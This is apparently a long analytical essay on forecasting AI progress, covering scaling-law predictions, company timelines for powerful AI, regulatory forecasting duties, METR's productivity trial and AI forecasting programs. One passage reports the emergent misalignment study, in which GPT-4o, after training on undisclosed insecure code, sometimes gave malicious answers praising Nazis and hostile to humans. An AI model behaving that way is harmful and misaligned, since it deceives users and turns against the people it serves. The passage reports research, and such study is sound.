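where C is the amount of computing, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict every token of a text.

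Suppose three small models have losses of 2.40, 1.90 and 1.60, and each used 100 times as much computing as the one before. The first hundredfold increase cut the loss by 0.50 and the second by 0.30, or 60% as much. If that pattern continues, two more increases will cut it by 0.18 and about 0.11, to 1.31. In this example c is 1.15, the level the losses are approaching.

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It extrapolated from models that had each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation, and it used no partial results from GPT-4's training. OpenAI reports that the final loss was very close to the prediction.

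The other predictions were about HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model has to write a short program. OpenAI predicted the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that solve a problem, from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computing. It assumed that

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. A formula like this can produce what looks like a sudden leap. Suppose one small model solves a problem 0.01% of the time, and another with ten times the computing solves it 1% of the time. The left-hand side has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, a model with 1,000 times more computing will solve the problem about 56% of the time.

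OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI didn't say how much worse, or why. One possible reason is that when a model is expected to solve almost every problem, even a few mistakes can make the prediction wrong.

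This is good evidence that a company can predict some of a model's results from much smaller models. But OpenAI published the predictions only in March 2023, together with the results, so outsiders have to trust its account of when it made them. It also gave no credible intervals, so readers can't tell how accurate it expected the predictions to be.

Other abilities were harder to predict. The Hindsight Neglect test requires a model to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, and the trend suggested GPT-4 would do worse still, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI also reported no advance prediction for MMLU, the benchmark that Hypermind's forecasters got so wrong, although GPT-4 set the record on it.

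### What happened to the plan

In the same report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It doesn't seem to have published any such predictions with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. It had not said it would publish them, so it may have registered some privately.

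Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models is probably the closest example from another laboratory. Meta extrapolated from small models to predict how its largest one would do on a set of school science questions, and slightly underestimated the result. Like OpenAI, Meta published the prediction and the outcome together.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of the company's main models since GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, which would mean a probability above 45%, and Pachocki associates that level with major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity.

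He stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. So even a perfect prediction of loss leaves out most of what people want to know. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI had learned to get much more out of a model after its initial training, especially by teaching it to reason at length. Someone who had known GPT-5.2's loss in 2023 would probably have expected another GPT-4. (The comparison is a little uncertain, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens and may not have corrected for it.)

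Pachocki also made his own prediction, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. This is harder to check than the HumanEval predictions, because almost any impressive result at that loss would seem to confirm it. Other companies can't easily test it either. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, its loss per token is 1.2 when the word is one token and 0.6 when it is two.

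### Predictions fixed in public

Academics have done something closer to what OpenAI planned. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, published their prediction formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them four months later on models that did not yet exist. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 77 publicly available models on well-known benchmarks.
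2. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers, which together captured about 97% of the variation between models. The most important is roughly an average of all the scores.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts those three numbers into a score on some other test. They used only the weaker models for this, and checked the curve on the stronger ones.

The tests included four tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly at a certain size. Two were arithmetic, one was unscrambling words and one was answering questions in Persian. By 1 September, Ruan and colleagues had 20 new models to test, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models used to fit the curves. They report that the predictions matched the results well. In their earlier checks, curves based only on the amount of computing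 had been much less accurate, probably because some developers get better performance than others from the same amount of computing.

The test was fair, since the formulas were public before the models were. But the method can't predict how good next year's models will be, because it needs a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks before it can predict the score on another test. Some of the predictions may also have been easy. An S-shaped curve flattens near 100%, so it is easy to predict that a very strong model will be good at three-digit subtraction. Ruan and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with their arithmetic tasks and dropped some of the better models from the fit to make the prediction harder.

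Researchers also showed that they could predict GPT-4's results on tests of AI agents from the results of weaker models. This is useful evidence for the method, but GPT-4's scores were already known, so it wasn't a registered prediction.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic has made the boldest dated forecast of any large AI company. In March 2025, it wrote on a web page about its advice to the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use a computer in all the ways a person can.

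In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make this forecast checkable. He first had to work out how confident Anthropic was. Anthropic's letter to the government on 6 March (Anthropic, 2025) was more cautious than the web page and, as Greenblatt quotes it, said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". He treated the forecast as a probability of about 50%.

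He then listed three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- run AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do now;
- do virtually all the scientific research and development that a typical company's staff could do remotely;
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will call the forecast false. His rule is unclear about partial success, so the two sides could go on arguing if AI could run AI research by then but was still bad at most office jobs. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

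A miss would also be weaker evidence than a hit. Anthropic's 50% forecast implies a 50% chance of a miss, and Greenblatt's 6% implies a 94% chance, so a miss would favour his view by less than two to one (0.94 ÷ 0.50). A hit would favour Anthropic's by about eight to one (0.50 ÷ 0.06).

Greenblatt wanted evidence sooner than July 2027, but he knew of no forecasts from Anthropic for early 2026 except one about computer code. So he wrote a timeline on Anthropic's behalf by compressing the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length.

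| Date | Speed of the company's research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all the work | Virtually all |

Greenblatt expected engineers to be working at about 1.75 times their normal speed by the end of 2026, with AI usually completing tasks that would take a person nearly a day. His main argument was that METR's long-run trend was too slow to meet Anthropic's date. On that trend, AI would be completing three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's record passed three hours in May, more than seven months early, which weakens his argument but doesn't make Anthropic's forecast likely. Greenblatt had said that even if the first half of 2026 matched his timeline for Anthropic,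 he would raise the forecast's probability from 6% to only about 15%.

By November, there was some evidence that AI was speeding up AI research a lot. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Greenblatt had estimated that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only 70%, so a doubling would be well beyond what he expected. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the finding as development being twice as fast as last year, which is a different comparison because some of the gain since last year could come from more computing power or more staff.

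On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, said that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though they might "in the near future". By his account, AI had not yet met the first of Greenblatt's three tests. Other parts of Anthropic's description look closer to being met. Amodei had written in an essay that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. In late November thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but also described AI as still "remarkably bad" at writing.

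Anthropic's more recent statements give later or less precise dates. Dagens' *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* reports the range from Amodei's January 2026 essay. The February range comes from an interview, quoted in Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026), in which Amodei also gave a 90% chance within ten years. The June statement is from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026).

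| Date of statement | When powerful AI might arrive | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | The same |
| January 2026 | Within one to two years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| February 2026 | Perhaps in one to three years | February 2027 to February 2029 |
| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 |

A phrase such as "a year or two" refers to a later date each time someone repeats it, so readers have to work out the dates themselves. Under the June wording, powerful AI would arrive at about the time Greenblatt plans to call the original forecast false, or up to a year later.

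Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is wide enough that powerful AI in early 2029 would still fit a forecast of early 2027. By September, CBS News was reporting that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress.

Anthropic's decisions could also affect the outcome. It has put off the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and it will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, Anthropic could fairly say its forecast assumed nobody would slow down, but it would have been better to state that assumption in March 2025.

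### Ninety per cent of the code

Also in March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. This was the nearest thing to an intermediate test. He added that AI "may" be writing practically all code within a year, but no outcome could have shown that second forecast to be wrong, because it said only "may".

Greenblatt believed in late 2025 that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he considered the question somewhat complicated. According to Infobae, Amodei said in February 2026 that it was already true inside Anthropic. But Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Both statements could be accurate if Amodei was counting all the lines that AI writes, including code that people try once and throw away. If merged code is the right measure, Anthropic's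 published figure doesn't show that AI was writing 90% of the company's code by the deadline or even eight months later. If the forecast meant all the code in the world, it was almost certainly wrong.

Greenblatt also doubts that the share of code written by AI matters much. In autumn 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet some of the engineers estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. A forecast of that speed-up would have been more informative, although the speed-up is harder to measure than lines of code.

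### Targets

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called these dates "internal goals" and said the company might be quite wrong about them, though people often quote them as forecasts.

The difference between a target and a forecast matters when someone grades them. A company may sensibly set a target it gives itself only a 40% chance of meeting, because the target makes people work harder. If it sets ten such targets and meets four, its private expectations were well calibrated, but a reader who took the targets as forecasts would count six misses. Unless the company publishes a probability, outsiders cannot tell whether it was overconfident or had deliberately set an ambitious target.

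A company also works to meet its own target, and it may get to judge whether it has succeeded. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its target of a research intern, which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security (September 2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's verdict is defensible because human interns need supervision too, but a sceptic who had expected an intern to finish most half-day tasks alone could just as reasonably disagree.

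OpenAI still has time to avoid this problem with its March 2028 target for an automated researcher. It could publish a test now, name an outside judge and state how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

### What the rules require

The clearest duty to forecast is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires companies that sign to define levels of risk for the most capable models. They must also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest level they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

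These estimates could become a valuable set of registered predictions, since a regulator holds dated copies. But the code requires companies to publish only a summary of their safety frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive information from it. A company can therefore comply without publishing its estimated dates. Each company's estimates also refer to its own risk levels, so two companies could forecast the same date for very different levels of risk.

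Companies' voluntary safety frameworks have required less. In its original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI said it would forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safeguards, but it did not commit to publishing those forecasts. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, required the company to make informal forecasts of whether further training would improve a model's test results before the next round of tests. This was a sensible precaution, but the forecasts covered only a few months and didn't have to include a probability.

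In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed five principles for a law on the most advanced AI: risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. The five do not include a duty to publish forecasts, though lawmakers could add one to the rules on risk assessment.

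## What is a public forecast record good for, and where does it mislead?

If AI companies and researchers published more of their predictions, other people could use the records to measure how surprising a new result is, decide whose views to trust, correct errors that a whole field shares, and warn governments in time. The evidence is strongest for the first use.

### Measuring surprise

In 2025 METR ran a trial to test whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster, and collected forecasts of the result beforehand. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Before the assignment, the developers estimated how long the task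 would take with and without AI. METR also described the projects and the trial's design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered to pay them for accurate predictions.

| Who estimated it, and when | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists, before the trial | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, before the trial | 38% less |
| Developers, before each task | 24% less |
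| Developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Even after reading about the projects, the experts expected AI to save more than a third of the time. Without their forecasts, a reader could have said afterward that AI obviously wouldn't help developers who knew their code so well. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation between predicted and actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed, and after the trial they still believed it had made them faster.

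The experts gave single numbers, so we can't tell whether they thought a slowdown was almost impossible or just unlikely. Their payment fell with the square of the error but never went below zero, so it wasn't a proper scoring rule, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. The study's result is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even 2% more is far from what the experts predicted.

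METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The true time saving was therefore probably larger.

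*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI cut task time by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially. The developers' forecasts may therefore have contained some information about where AI would help.

The experts had predicted the effect of the tools that developers were using in the first half of 2025, so the later figures shouldn't count in their favour. They were wrong about the trial even if AI saves 38% of the time today.

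Owain Evans and his colleagues collected expectations about a much stranger result. Evans leads research at Truthful AI, an AI safety non-profit. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the model didn't mention to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the team called *emergent misalignment*. For example, when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. In an interview with Filan (2025) on the podcast AXRP, Evans said the rate of malicious answers was about 6% on questions the team had fixed in advance and 20% on questions it had picked because bad answers were common.

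Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of plausible findings, with the real ones among them, and asked how surprising each would be. This was a sensible design, because anyone asked only whether a model trained on flawed code would praise Hitler will guess that one did. According to Evans, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers surveyed found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

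After publication, some people on X said they had expected the result. Evans could reply that researchers who didn't know the result had not expected it. One critic accepted this but said he disagreed with those researchers. Another person said he had predicted the result, but he had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways.

Evans described the exercise to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as a "little survey". People rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can score the answers. The survey also couldn't test whether researchers would have thought of the possibility themselves. Evans's team found the effect by accident, after models trained on flawed code rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values. A forecasting platform could hardly have posted a question about it in advance.

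### Deciding whom to believe

Many people want forecasting records mainly to decide whom to trust about risks that may be decades away. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If people with better short-run records had tended to hold one of these views, that would have been a reason to take it more seriously.

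The Forecasting Research Institute divided forecasters into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved, then compared the groups' median estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

People usually use forecast records to give accurate forecasters more weight, but this doesn't help them choose between estimates from forecasters with equally good records. Suppose half of the participants put a risk at 1% and half at 10%, and both halves have been equally accurate. The average is 5.5%, and weighting by accuracy doesn't change it, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

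One likely reason is that people with very different long-run views can expect similar things in the short run. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still hold Erdil's view if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards machines that can do every job. If the two men made the same forecasts for next year's benchmarks, they would get the same forecasting scores whatever happened.

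An outcome helps decide between two forecasters' views only if they gave it different probabilities. If a worried forecaster had given a 30% chance of AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an unworried one had given 20%, the medal should shift the odds between their views by a factor of only 1.5.

The best reply is that 38 resolved questions are too few, because scores on them depend partly on luck, which hides any link between skill and belief. With 169 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), so the Institute would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

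After more questions resolve in 2030, the Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views of long-term risk. For now, a good record is a reason to trust someone's forecast for next year, but it adds very little support to their forecast for 2100.

### Correcting a shared bias

Members of a field can learn from a public forecast record that most of them were wrong in the same direction, even if none of them remembers being wrong. Knowing about this bias should help them forecast better, but nobody appears to have tested whether experts forecast AI progress better after seeing their own misses.

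There is some evidence from other subjects that reviewing misses helps forecasters. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes a review of past futurists by the writer Dan Luu, who found that the relatively accurate ones knew their subjects deeply and tended to have learned from earlier errors. The poor ones seldom examined their errors seriously, and often promoted new predictions by citing a few old ones that had come true or sounded as if they had. But reviewing misses may not be what improves accuracy, since careful people may do it and also forecast well for other reasons.

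Philip Tetlock's later tournaments provide stronger evidence that forecasters can improve. People randomly assigned to about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning had Brier scores roughly 10% better than people who received none. But this result doesn't show whether forecasters improve when they see their own past mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by sending a random half of its LEAP panel their past scores before each survey.

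People can also learn the wrong lesson from a miss. Forecasters underestimated AI on MATH and MMLU, but the experts in METR's trial overestimated how much time AI would save. Someone who decides to expect more from AI in general will do better on questions about benchmarks like these and worse on questions about time savings. Ajeya Cotra felt she had been too cautious about benchmarks in earlier years, then overestimated nearly all of them in 2025. Epoch AI's analyst didn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much after overestimating SWE-bench Verified, since the miss may have been chance.

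A statistician can instead correct a group's forecasts without asking anyone to change their mind. Suppose that events a group calls 20% likely have happened 35% of the time. The odds were then about 0.54 rather than 0.25, or 2.15 times as high. If the group now says 10%, multiplying the odds by 2.15 raises the forecast to about 19%. Metaculus tried a more flexible version on forecasts made by AI programs, and it improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. But the correction needs many resolved questions, and the large errors in forecasts about AI are too few and too closely related to provide a reliable factor.

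### Warning policymakers

A 2025 study of AI and biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how forecasts could help governments. The Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Institute also asked how the risk would change if AI gained certain abilities. The median estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

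Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this before 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, compared AI systems with virologists on the test, OpenAI's o3 seemed to have reached that level already. It had come out in April 2025, only months after the experts gave their answers. By their own estimates, the risk might already be five times as high as they had thought.

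The experts' forecast alone would have been a poor warning, because a government that relied on it might have prepared for 2030. Officials couldn't have judged how much to worry from the test score alone. Together, the two showed that a condition the experts considered dangerous had apparently arrived years early.

The experts' median estimate fell back to 0.4% when the study asked them to assume that governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and that AI companies protected their models better. Sempere argues that forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them to inform a particular decision. In his example, someone thinking of starting a company can look up how often start-ups succeed, estimate their own chances, and compare the likely earnings with those from keeping their job. The biological study is closer to this than most AI forecasting, because officials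 can compare the estimated risk with and without a policy.

Still, the risk estimates may be badly wrong, and nobody will be able to score them for a long time. Even a quiet decade would be only slight evidence that the yearly risk is 0.3% rather than 1.5%. Matching virologists on a written test also doesn't show that AI can help a novice grow a virus in a laboratory.

Participants in the AI Digest survey for 2025 made a similar mistake about timing when they thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise its rating for biological and similar risks. Epoch AI found from their explanations that many doubted AI could devise truly new threats. They seem to have been right about that so far, but they also didn't expect AI to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

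### Easy questions and important ones

People who want a question with a clear answer often choose a benchmark, even if they care about something else. The median forecast for RE-Bench in 2025 was almost exactly right. But Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A person could therefore forecast RE-Bench perfectly without knowing when AI will automate research.

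METR's trial showed how large the gap between a benchmark and useful work can be. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of what a task required on several of the trial's projects. But it typically left out important tests and documentation or broke the projects' style rules. The projects' maintainers would send such work back, even though a benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count it as a success.

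Questions about automating jobs can also miss changes that make those jobs unnecessary. Sempere notes that a company may design a new kind of restaurant around what machines do well instead of automating an existing one, just as portable music players gave people something different from a concert. If a question asks what share of waiters' tasks machines will perform, the answer could stay low even if restaurants with no waiters took most of the customers.

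Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, wrote that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, except on revenue.

### Who volunteers, and what they influence

A voluntary record can misrepresent a field even if every forecast in it is honest. Suppose 500 researchers in a field expect fast progress and the other 500 expect slow progress. If 15% of the first group and 5% of the second publish forecasts, the record will contain 75 forecasts of fast progress and 25 of slow progress. If progress then turns out to be fast, the record will make the field look far-sighted, although it was evenly divided.

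METR had a similar problem in its second experiment, because the developers keenest on AI tended not to take part. METR could at least estimate the effect because it had asked developers about it. People who collect public forecasts usually have no list of the people who decided not to make one.

A forecast can also influence what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. He later changed this to every two years. Chip companies came to plan their research around the expected pace, so the trend continued partly because they worked to keep up with it.

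A public forecast could influence the AI benchmark score it predicts, since some companies already optimise their models for benchmarks. Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. If a well-known forecast is 90%, a team may feel that it has to reach that score. If it did so by training its model narrowly for the test, the forecast would be right, but the score would mean less than the forecaster had assumed. There is no sign that this happened in 2025, when the best score fell short of the median forecast.

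### AI programs as a baseline

AI forecasting programs could fill some of the gaps in the record. They can answer every question on a fixed schedule, even when no researcher volunteers, and anyone who keeps a record could publish the programs' answers as a baseline. They are also cheap. In Metaculus's contest for such programs in autumn 2025, the 15 best cost about $1.40 per question. At that price, weekly forecasts on 100 questions would cost about $7,300 a year.

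AI forecasting programs are probably accurate enough to be useful. In Metaculus's general tournament in spring 2026, a program based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse than a typical committed forecaster, ranking 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. It also ranked 33rd in the full field of 1,130 people, but most of them answered few questions.

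The best human forecasters were still ahead of AI models in the comparisons available by May 2026. A team of professional forecasters had beaten a team of programs in all four quarters that Metaculus analysed. In the last of these, the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points on Metaculus's scale (95% confidence interval 11 to 29). By May 2026 the best single model was about 16 points behind the professionals. If the trend continues in a straight line, models will catch up around June 2027.

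The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with that of superforecasters in 2024. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. This looks like strong support for AI forecasters, since superforecasters are the people they would replace.

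But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many who expected an early AI win thought it would mean little. The human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or finance, where access to large amounts of data helps AI. The organisers also test several systems every two weeks, and one may eventually beat the human forecasters by luck. If 20 systems each have a 2% chance of doing so, there is about a 33% chance that at least one will.

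Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in playing down AI progress. But the objections are sound, and most come from the survey's own participants. Good Judgment also reported that superforecasters still led the overall ranking and were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on questions taken from prediction markets.

A baseline should stay comparable from year to year, even if it doesn't beat the best people. That is difficult when the baseline is an AI model. If the record-keeper switches to a better model every year, a human forecaster's lead may shrink even though she is as good as before. Keeping the same model avoids this, but its knowledge goes out of date and its forecasts get worse. One compromise is to run the old and new models together for a few months and publish the difference.

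Today's models can't provide a baseline for 2021, because they were trained on text about what happened afterwards. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. A model's forecasts therefore need to be recorded before the outcome, just as a researcher's do. Programs that search the web may also find forecasts that people have already published. If a program mostly copies the Metaculus median, comparing Metaculus's forecasters with it will reveal very little.

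These comparisons cover many subjects, so they don't show how well AI programs forecast AI itself. The programs learned from human writing, so they may repeat the field's usual mistakes about benchmarks or usefulness. A record-keeper should therefore also publish a simple extension of the past trend, which takes almost no effort and can use the same method every year.
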